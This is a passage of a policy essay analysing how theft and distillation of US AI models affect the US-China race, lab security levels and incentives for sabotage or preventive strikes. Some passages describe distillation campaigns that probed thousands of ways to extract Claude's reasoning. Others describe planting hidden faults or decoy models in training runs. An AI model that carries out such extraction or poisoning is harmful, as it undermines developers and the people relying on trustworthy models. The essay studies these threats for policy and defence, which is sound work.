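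The testers do not convert these scores into months, but McGuire reads them as a lag of about six months, and he puts China six to eight months behind overall. For a government worried about cyberwar, these scores are probably a better guide than K3's results on general benchmarks.

Gaps expressed as percentages are less useful, because a small difference in scores can take months to close if progress on a test is slow, or weeks if it is fast. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent.

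Most of these comparisons also cover only released models. American companies keep some of their most advanced models private, so the development lead could be longer than the tests suggest.

### What Chinese models cost to build

Few public figures exist for the full cost of a model, but Epoch AI estimates the compute used for training. Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. OpenAI used perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released that August, although Epoch AI labels this estimate speculative. By these estimates, Moonshot used about a sixteenth as much compute, and its model scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

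That ratio is far below the 65 per cent Mansfield found, but Mansfield counted research, equipment and marketing costs, whereas these estimates leave out failed experiments, data and salaries. Kimi was also a weaker model than GPT-5, and the last few points of performance may be the most expensive to gain.

A small training budget does not prove that a company copied anything, either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, slightly more than Kimi, and scored 140.

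Following the leader may also be getting more expensive. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs specialised chips to run. McGuire notes that it costs $3 per million tokens, more than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models.

### What the leader gets for its money

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and American models leak to China after four months. An investment that stretches the development lead to nine months, the figure Ahmed raises as a possibility, then buys no extra time:

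$$\min(6, 4) = \min(9, 4) = 4 \text{ months}$$

The investment still extends the lead when theft fails. If theft succeeds only half the time, the three extra months add 1.5 months to the expected lead. The investment may also pay for itself commercially, since a company's American competitors are usually closer behind than its Chinese ones.

Leakage also limits how long the leader can slow down without losing its lead. McGuire wants a larger lead because it would give Washington time to regulate AI without falling behind. But if the United States stopped improving its models for safety, China would have a copy of the best one after four months, whether its own researchers needed six months or nine to match it. China could then pull ahead only through its own research. Besides distillation and spying, tilmanr and Schaeffer list smuggled chips, purchased training environments and help from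 American models among the sources of Chinese progress. If American models improved more slowly, China would have less new material to distil, but it could keep using the smuggled chips.

### Why a fixed lag can hide a growing gap

A lead in months does not show how much better the leader's model is. That also depends on the pace of progress, v:

$$\text{capability gap} = v \times \min(D, L)$$

Epoch AI's index gives a rough value for v. The best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 150 in August 2025, or about 1.5 points a month. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, which implies about 2 points a month. A four-month lag therefore amounts to about 6 points at the earlier pace and 8 at the later one.

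The table applies this to the example. The two faster rates are invented.

| Points gained per month | Development lead | Theft lag | Effective lead | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | 8 points |
| 2 | 9 months | 4 months | 4 months | 8 points |
| 4 | 9 months | 4 months | 4 months | 16 points |
| 20 | 9 months | 4 months | 4 months | 80 points |

If China gets every American model after four months, stretching the American development lead from six to nine months doesn't change the gap between the two countries, but doubling the pace of American research doubles it. An American government that expects its models to leak therefore gains little by slowing China's research and a good deal by speeding up its own. This weakens one argument for export controls, though they still limit how many copies of a stolen model China can run. The United States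 also still has a strong reason to go faster, although leakage is supposed to calm the race.

If AI speeds up AI research, the capability gap matters more than the lag in months. At ten times today's pace, China would have to cut the theft lag from four months to about 12 days to keep the gap at 8 points. Better AI hackers might shorten the lag, but recruiting an insider or waiting for access to a guarded network could still take months. Kokotajlo's estimates of a decisive lead suggested that four months could then be long enough to win.

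Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will accelerate so sharply. Most technologies run into diminishing returns, and AI also needs chips and electricity, which better software cannot immediately provide. If progress slowed to 1 point a month, the same lag would leave a gap of only 4 points.

Recent evidence suggests acceleration, though not yet tenfold. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. JS Denain of Epoch AI said in an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, that OpenAI's researchers had been doubling their spending on its coding agent every month. He took this as a sign that they find AI useful in their work, but he did not think the published data were strong evidence that AI research was about to accelerate by itself.

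### Whether the follower should wait or race

A country that can copy the leader cheaply has a reason to wait. It avoids paying for failed experiments and never falls further behind than the time it takes to steal the leader's technology. But it cannot get ahead by copying alone, and one-way leakage makes getting ahead unusually valuable because its rival could not copy its advances in return.

In the next table, the leading country would be nine months ahead without leakage, and leakage, where it occurs, shortens that lead by four months. If each month of lead is worth the same amount, a country's stake in the race is the lead it would have if it won plus the lead its rival would have if the rival won.

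| | American lead | Chinese lead | Stake for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Leakage in both directions | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Leakage only to China | 4 months | 9 months | 13 months |

One-way leakage lowers the stakes of the race equally for both countries, but only by half as much as leakage in both directions. If the United States wins, its technology leaks to China, so the United States gains less and China loses less. If China wins, its gain and the American loss are the same as they would be without leakage.

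Suppose the extra cost to China of racing rather than copying equals the value of two months of lead. With leakage in both directions, racing is worthwhile if its chance of putting China ahead is more than 2 in 8, or 25 per cent. With leakage only to China, the chance need only exceed 2 in 13, or about 15 per cent. China can also still copy if the attempt fails, so it can try unusual methods that would be reckless for a country without that fallback.

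If only a lead of more than six months is dangerous, one-way leakage gives the two countries different kinds of stakes. Neither could win or lose anything important if technology leaked in both directions. Under one-way leakage, only a Chinese lead would be long enough to matter, so China would race to get one and the United States would race to prevent it. The American government might then race hard even if it had no hope of dominating China.

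Arbel and Tokson reach a more comforting conclusion. They argue that a leader that speeds up pulls its competitors along, so the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it, "and vice versa". Their evidence that Chinese progress would speed up America is weak. Their example is Meta, which reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. But DeepSeek had published that model, so the example does not show that a secret Chinese advance would reach the United States.

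Racing is also worthwhile for China only if it has a good enough chance of winning. It has far fewer chips than the United States, and as Chhabra puts it, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." If Chinese leaders put their chance of overtaking the United States at 5 per cent, even the stakes in the last row would not justify the cost in the example.

### Whether China is running the same race

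The calculation assumes that China wants the most capable AI. That may be wrong if, as Lohn argues, Chinese companies are racing for users while American ones try to build AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China's free models need only be good enough for many jobs. These models take customers from American companies and reduce the influence Washington would have as the world's main supplier. Wu (2026) similarly argues in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?* that cheap Chinese models are eroding profits on premium AI.

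Some of Beijing's choices fit Lohn's account. It blocks American AI services at home, and as of April 2026 Chinese companies had bought none of the advanced chips Washington had recently allowed them to buy. Lohn infers that Beijing would accept a temporary shortage to build its own chip industry. A government that thought it was months from a decisive race would probably have bought the chips.

Other evidence suggests that China wants both reach and capability. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). According to Chhabra, the heads of China's leading laboratories repeatedly complain about their lack of compute. The laboratories' focus on cheap models may therefore be a response to scarce chips, and it could change if chips became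 plentiful.

If Lohn is right, leakage serves China's aims well without making it race. A model four months behind the frontier can still win customers, and China would put little value on the nine-month lead in the table. Publishing a model's weights to win users would also give away any lead China had with that model.

The United States could lose that protection. Chhabra expects the Chinese Communist Party's desire for control to make it wary of releasing models that can hack China's own infrastructure. Those are also the models in which a lead would matter most militarily.

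### What formal models of races add

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses game theory to model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Teams can move faster by taking less care. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

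With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the result is simple. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. It prefers to lose if

$$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e), \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. It takes more risk when its advantage is smaller or the follower is more resentful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

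Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualified that finding with a model in which the more capable team is likely, but not certain, to win. Learning how capable a rival is makes the race safer if the two teams turn out to be far apart, but more dangerous if they are nearly equal, because each then sees that taking slightly less care could decide the result. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning.

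In both models, information means knowledge of how capable a rival is. This covers what a spy learns about a competitor's progress, but not the theft of its AI model, because that would change the follower's own capability.

Roussel and colleagues come closer to including leakage. In their model, a leading country and a trailing one each decide whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing is hardest to avoid when the countries are nearly level. One variable, the winner's advantage, is smaller when the benefits of superintelligence spill over to the loser. The smaller it is, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for both countries to prefer a pause. But the model uses the same winner's advantage whichever country wins, so it cannot represent one-way spillovers.

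None of the three models covers one-way leakage, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula can be extended to it by letting e, which measures how much a country minds losing, differ between the two countries. The leader's safety level then depends on the follower's e, because the leader has to keep the follower from gambling on low safety to win. Suppose the leader's advantage, Δ, is 0.3. If the United States leads and China expects to copy the winning model, China minds losing less, and its e might be 0.5. The United States can then choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If China leads by the same amount and the United States expects to get nothing, the American e is 1. China then chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent.

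This result depends on China copying the model after the race is over. If Chinese thefts during the race also halved America's advantage to 0.15, the safety level under an American lead would fall back to 0.3. Leakage during the race makes the leader less careful because it helps the other side catch up, and this can offset the extra care that comes from the loser benefiting from leakage afterwards.

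## How one-way leakage changes the incentive to tighten security

The examples so far have held the theft lag at four months, but a leading country can lengthen it by tightening security. Tighter security also slows research, because engineers share less with one another and wait longer for access to what they need. Tightening security therefore benefits the country only if theft is what limits its lead.

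### When hardening lengthens a lead

Suppose the United States leads by nine months and its models leak to China after four. A security programme raises the theft lag to twelve months but sets US research back two months. The effective lead rises from min(9, 4) = 4 months to min(7, 12) = 7 months.

A smaller programme could do better. If half the programme has half the effect at half the cost, the result is an eight-month lead.

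| Security programme | Development lead | Theft lag | Effective lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Half | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Full | 7 months | 12 months | 7 months |

Once stealing a model takes as long as developing one, extra security only slows the leader down.

The gain also depends on the size of the American lead, which several estimates put nearer six months than nine. Starting from six months, the full programme would cut the development lead to four, so the effective lead would stay at four. The gain also shrinks if theft is unreliable. If the lead is nine months and half of China's attempts fail, the expected lead without the programme is already 6.5 months, and the full programme adds only half a month.

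If nothing leaks from China, the same programme would shorten a Chinese lead from nine months to seven. By this calculation, one-way leakage gives only the United States a reason to tighten security.

### What it takes to stop a state

In a 2024 report on model weights, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended these levels to algorithmic secrets.

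| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | intrusion detection |
| 2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | no personal devices; monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | standard operations by leading state hackers | isolated networks; strict rules on foreign travel |
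| 5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | government-cleared staff or an equivalent; no remote work; living quarters on site |

RAND's level 4 concerns operations that the leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while level 5 concerns the handful they care about most. China would probably give top priority to stealing a model that promised a decisive lead, so the United States would need level 5. Even level 5 requires only that a developer could "plausibly" claim to stop most such operations.

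Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to cost little, level 3 to constrain staff noticeably, and levels 4 and 5 to change how the whole company works. The facilities for level 5 can take years to build. The half programme in the example is optimistic because much of the protection against a state comes from the last and most expensive measures.

Weights are easier to protect than methods because a company can keep them on a few servers. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about leaks through employees. Several cybersecurity specialists among them doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, but most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential.

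American laboratories are well short of level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at roughly level 3, with a few level 4 measures, such as Anthropic's practice of allowing only approved programs on some systems and limiting how fast data can leave its network. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. Both estimates come from outsiders, but recent accidents make a much higher rating hard to believe. In March 2026 a badly configured website system at Anthropic exposed information about its unreleased Mythos model, and the company later exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

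### Why companies stop short

A company that tightens security alone can lose its lead over a domestic rival without extending its country's lead over China. Suppose companies A and B are both American, A is two months ahead, and China steals each company's models four months after they are finished. If only A adopts the full programme and loses two months of research, A and B finish equivalent models at the same time. China still steals B's model four months later, so the American lead remains four months. If both companies adopt the programme, the American lead rises to seven months and A stays ahead of B. Each company might therefore accept a rule that binds both but refuse to go first.

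A company also bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost a company $1 billion in sales and the country another $9 billion in military and economic advantage, and preventing it would cost $3 billion. Prevention would be worthwhile for the country, but the company would lose $2 billion by paying for it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, points out that China could use stolen internal models to strengthen its armed forces and hacking operations. It concludes that companies cannot protect such models alone, because they lack the government's intelligence on attackers and its legal powers.

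In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) also rejects the argument that companies already have enough reason to protect themselves. He thinks they still operate like ordinary technology companies even though foreign intelligence services treat them as strategic targets. NSPM-11, the White House order on AI and national security, leaves companies free to refuse the government's help.

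The companies' plans reflect these incentives. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic was the only developer that said it intended to protect its weights from states, and that it did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned for nothing above level 4, and reserved that level for AI that could automate all of AI research at a competitive cost. The newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration* says laboratories' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development. That aim is sensible at levels 1 and 2 but probably impossible at level 5.

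Companies also lose business when they defend against distillation, because stricter checks turn away some honest customers. When Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse, it acknowledged that the policy harmed its relations with customers (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

### Whether the measures of 2026 reduced leakage

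American companies tightened their defences against distillation during 2026, which is a partial test of hardening. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, instead of banning them one at a time. It has trained classifiers, programs that recognise attempts to extract a model's abilities, and it shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. It can also require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

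These defences made distillation harder, but Chinese developers adapted. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba had used, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Another developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different method of extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. Blocking most attempts is therefore not enough to stop a developer that can make thousands of them cheaply.

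By December, Chinese developers were also changing providers. They rushed to Google's latest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the same report and adds that Google noticed a surge in suspicious demand, began banning accounts and was preparing further measures.

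This looks like the problem of companies A and B, where leakage moves to the provider with weaker defences, as it did when Zhipu gave up on Fable. But Gemini 4 is also new, and distillers are quick to try new models whatever other providers do, as MiniMax did when it switched to a new Claude model.

Total leakage may have fallen as well as shifted between American providers. For example, if Chinese developers collected 100 million fewer answers from Claude and GPT models and 80 million more from Gemini, the total would be down by 20 million. Nobody has published a total for all American providers, and each company sees only its own traffic. The best sign of a fall is the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, though American defences were only part of the reported cause.

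Blocking accounts does not stop Chinese developers from buying answers second-hand. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that purchases of other people's conversations are much harder to prevent. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Customers of such resellers may be ordinary programmers asking ordinary questions, so their requests need not look like distillation.

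A developer can also keep a model off general sale. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the latest version of Mythos, only to approved organisations, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But it sells Fable, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can help somebody acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the answers it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Withholding Mythos therefore protects its abilities less well than the lack of known attempts to distil it suggests. Unauthorised users also reached an early version of Mythos through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

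On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed the strictest limit of the year, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first export control on specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic could not comply without shutting both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government soon let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and it relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to let federal officials test future models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6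 to vetted partners.

Officials issued the order mainly because they feared that hostile users could get round Fable's safeguards, not to prevent distillation. It would have done little to stop distillation, because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale and the campaigns Anthropic reported mostly targeted its Opus models. DeepSeek's July campaign came after the episode ended.

A rule that covered every American provider would make it harder for distillers to move between them. Chen and Li report that Beijing has threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese AI companies. Even a perfect rule against distillation would not protect weights from theft, and it would make stealing them more attractive to a developer that could no longer train on American models' answers. The year's measures therefore test only hardening against distillation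 and provide almost no evidence about L, the theft lag for weights.

### Why China hardens while it is behind

Beijing has tightened its controls on researchers, data and company sales, even though China seems to have little incentive to tighten security. It has less to lose from theft than the United States, since its best models are usually weaker and many are free.

One reason is that security takes years to build, so a country that hopes to lead in 2030 has to start before then. If it waited until its laboratories were ahead, it would have to vet staff and build secure facilities while its rival was already trying to steal from them.

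Leakage from the United States also reduces how far China's own security measures set it back. Suppose Chinese secrecy slows China's research by two months, so that the American development lead grows from nine months to eleven. If China can still copy American models after four months, the effective American lead remains four months. Secrecy lowers China's chance of taking the lead, but theft keeps it from falling further behind in the meantime. If the United States successfully tightened its own security, China would lose this protection and feel the full effect of its slower research. Beijing might then loosen some of its controls, but it could also respond in a more dangerous way.

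China restricts its engineers but lets companies publish their model weights. It makes sense to control people first, because the state can stop publication at any time but cannot easily recover an engineer who has emigrated.

### What secrecy costs an open research system

Critics of hardening object that the United States leads partly because its openness attracts researchers from abroad and lets them exchange ideas, and that it could lose both advantages by copying China's controls. Some measures at levels 4 and 5 resemble those controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, reviews of publications and social media, and a duty to report personal relationships. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret groups, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. American security clearances are also normally open only to citizens.

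These costs could be much larger than the two months in the first example, because losing researchers slows progress every year. Suppose both countries advance at the same pace until American hardening makes American research 10 per cent slower. The development lead then shrinks by 1.2 months a year. If it starts at nine months and the theft lag is now twelve, it will fall to four months after

$$\frac{9 - 4}{1.2} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

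If tighter security slowed research by 20 per cent, then after about two years the United States would be worse off than if it had accepted the original four-month theft lag.

The June order restricted access by nationality, so Anthropic's own foreign employees could not lawfully use the models their company had just released. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, too short a time to show whether researchers would leave over a permanent rule.

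People who favour tighter security reply that most research could be exempt. Arnold, who has written books about the harms of government secrecy, would leave low-risk models unregulated and require military-grade security only for the most dangerous ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with the riskiest models that companies use internally, and having companies ask their staff what working conditions they could accept. Leading American companies already keep the weights of their best models secret, so guarding them better would take little from open science.

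This reply is convincing for weights, because a foreign researcher can use a model through a secure system without being able to copy the file. It is less convincing for algorithmic secrets, because the people who invent and improve a training method have to know it. Arnold would classify the methods behind high-risk models as state secrets and require federal clearance for the staff, which could exclude many of the foreign researchers the United States needs.

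The United States could instead protect its weights at level 5 and its methods less strictly. China would still learn some of the methods, but it would need time and chips to train models using those methods.

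## How one-way leakage changes the incentive to strike

A government that fears a rival's lead can also attack the rival's AI projects before the lead becomes dangerous. Leakage affects how much the government stands to gain from attacking.

### The strike calculation

In the simplest account of preventive war, a government strikes when the harm it expects from waiting exceeds the cost of attacking:

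$$P \times H > C$$

P is the chance that the rival will dominate the country considering a strike, H is the harm to that country if this happens, and C is what it loses by striking, including through any retaliation. Suppose H is 100 and C is 30. Suppose also that a country with a nine-month lead has a 50 per cent chance of dominating its rival, and a country with a four-month lead has a 10 per cent chance. As before, leakage cuts a nine-month lead to four months.

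| | Expected harm to China if the US leads | Expected harm to the US if China leads | Who has reason to strike when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 50 | 50 | either country |
| Leakage in both directions | 10 | 10 | neither |
| Leakage only to China | 10 | 50 | only the United States |

Stealing a copy of the leading model limits China's losses if the United States wins the race. The United States has no similar protection if China leads.

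The insurance also has to be reliable. If China's thefts succeed with probability r, its expected harm is 10r + 50(1 − r), which falls below 30 only if r is more than one half.

A strike can fail or provoke retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for a nuclear first strike that can be adapted to attacks on data centres. If the attack succeeds without retaliation with probability π, costs I to carry out, and brings damage D if it goes wrong, the harm it prevents must exceed

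$$\frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{\pi}$$

If I is 10 and D is 100, the threshold is about 22 when π is 0.9 and 120 when π is 0.5. An expected harm of 50 would therefore justify covert sabotage that the victim probably could not trace, but not a missile attack with an even chance of retaliation. Destroying a data centre leaves the victim's nuclear missiles intact, so π is likely to be low for any open attack.

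Nuclear weapons are also a form of insurance, and both countries have them. Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed. If American missiles cut China's chance of dominating from 50 to 20 per cent, the expected harm to the United States would be 20, and it would not strike either. One-way leakage therefore matters most if AI can overcome nuclear deterrence.

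### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and that no government would make the attempt because every government expects this. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear retaliation, an attack under MAIM would come before the rival succeeds.

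A government would escalate in steps, first spying on a project and then secretly damaging it, for example by degrading a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. They think the world is already in this situation because of the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging AI projects.

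*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and has the means to damage them. Like premise 3, that leakage would limit either country's lead, this condition has to hold for both countries. If Chinese spies can enter American laboratories but American spies cannot enter Chinese ones, China can sabotage American projects covertly, while the United States may have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. Satellites can show the United States where China's large data centres are, but not what the chips inside are training.

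Good access to American laboratories also weakens China's motive for sabotaging them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. If so, China could copy American models and would have less need to disable them. Under one-way leakage, the United States would then have the stronger motive for sabotage but the poorer means of carrying it out.

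Hendrycks and Khoja explain why a state might still strike even if it could steal the technology. They expect the decisive step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research without human help. A small lead could then soon become overwhelming, and a copy that arrived months later would offer little protection. The disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI progresses and how long a stolen copy takes to arrive.

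Other critics doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has unclear red lines, that rivals have limited visibility, and that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can work even if nobody identifies the saboteur, because the developer still loses its project. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. No country has shut down the American power grid by hacking, although the US government has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a military response.

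MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, argues that rivals could not monitor the red lines. Abecassis worries that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this would take months to years.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that gives up its project to avoid an attack loses the same thing as a country that is attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still push a determined country towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defences. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim that MAIM would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

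In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold questions whether governments can observe one another's progress at all. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government still cannot know when to sabotage a project it cannot see. If the United States sees much less than China does, it is more likely to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

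Some critics would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on surviving the shocks that advanced AI may bring. Such resilience is attractive under one-way leakage because it lowers H for the United States without requiring spies in Chinese laboratories.

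### Stealing instead of sabotaging

A country that can copy its rival's models has a good reason not to damage them. If China delayed the next American model by six months, it would wait six months longer for its own copy. Theft also costs less than a war and brings no retaliation if nobody notices it.

But an intruder who can copy a model may also be able to alter it or corrupt its training data. Hendrycks and his co-authors put the theft of weights on the same step of their escalation ladder as covert attacks on training runs. A security team that finds an intruder may not be able to tell whether the goal was theft or sabotage, and the government may assume it was sabotage.

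Katzke and Futerman treated theft and attack as substitutes, but a country can steal first and then attack. Suppose a theft leaves China four months behind and both countries then advance at the same pace. If China stopped American research for six months, it would end up two months ahead, and the United States would be unable to catch up by copying China's work. Having a recent copy of an American model would make this sabotage more attractive, because China would depend less on the next one. China would still need enough chips to keep up the pace.

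Theft may therefore only delay sabotage, because China has the most reason to leave American projects alone while it expects to keep copying them, and the least when it thinks it can finish the AI race by itself.

### A leader about to be overtaken

The United States might also consider striking while it is ahead. If it assigns probability q to China overtaking it and building a nine-month lead, its expected harm is 50q, which exceeds the harm from striking once q is above 60 per cent. If the United States could steal as well as China can, its expected harm would be only 10 even if China were certain to gain that lead, and it would have no reason to strike.

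Waiting may still be wiser, since China might never take the lead. An early strike makes sense only if a later one would be much harder, for example because China was moving its computers into protected sites or would soon have AI good enough to defend them.

Leading powers have faced this choice before. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, although it expected both to become more dangerous. It has used force to hold back Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran's capacity to retaliate was far smaller than China's is today. These cases suggest that fear of being overtaken often leads to plans for an attack, and that governments usually decide whether to carry them out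 based on the harm they expect to suffer.

### Sudden hardening

If the United States tightened its security enough to restore a nine-month lead, China's expected harm in the example would rise from 10 to 50, and China would have a reason to strike that it did not have before.

Hardening would also make a cyberattack less likely to succeed, so China would have a stronger motive to strike and fewer covert ways to do it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney accordingly lists a recommendation that people who favour MAIM should not pursue level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Stopping short of level 5 would leave American models easier to steal as well as to sabotage.

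How quickly the protection arrives also matters. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and note that rivals could sabotage it during construction. They fear that even rumours of such a project could cause alarm. A rival that learned of one would have several years left to steal or attack, and would know its chances were getting worse.

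This danger has been compared with missile defence in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences by treaty in 1972, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. One proposal for AI is a similar understanding that neither country will fortify its data centres, with inspections to confirm what each is building. China could learn from inspections what it otherwise learns from spying, but it would not get a copy of the model.

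Washington could replace the copy only by promising to share the benefits or leave China's government alone. Delaney doubts that any promise would bind a country that had become dominant. But Delaney mentions the unusual possibility that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule.

How China would react to sudden hardening is unknown. When Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation in 2026, Chinese developers turned to Google's models. But they had another supplier then, and no American company was close to a decisive lead.

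The danger of a strike is greatest from states with weak AI industries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. China could still rely on its own research.

### Whether a government would trust its stolen copy

Premise 4 is that both governments know a lead will be short. A government with a stolen model will feel safe only if it thinks the copy is complete, reasonably current and free of tampering.

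Suppose China's spies have an 80 per cent chance of obtaining a model, but its leaders think there is only a 60 per cent chance that what they obtain will be sound. The chance of useful insurance is then

$$0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

which is just below the one half that kept China from striking in the example. A theft can therefore succeed without calming the thief.

Delaney points out that China could plant hidden faults in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that either might stop the United States from trusting its own models for military work. An American developer could do the same to a thief by planting a faulty decoy model, or by announcing that it had. The announcement would take almost no effort and might keep a stolen model out of Chinese weapons, but it would also remove some of the reassurance that makes a strike less likely.

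Even if China distrusted a stolen model, it could still use it for much of its AI research, because engineers can check the code the model writes. It would be harder to trust the model with an air defence network, where a hidden fault might appear only in a war.

The incentive to strike also depends on leaders believing that AI could bring dominance. According to Delaney, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that language models will lead to superintelligence. If Beijing shares this scepticism, it has little reason to strike whether or not it can steal the technology. The insurance that theft provides would then make no difference until Beijing changed its mind, which could happen suddenly.

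### What players and scenario writers did after a theft

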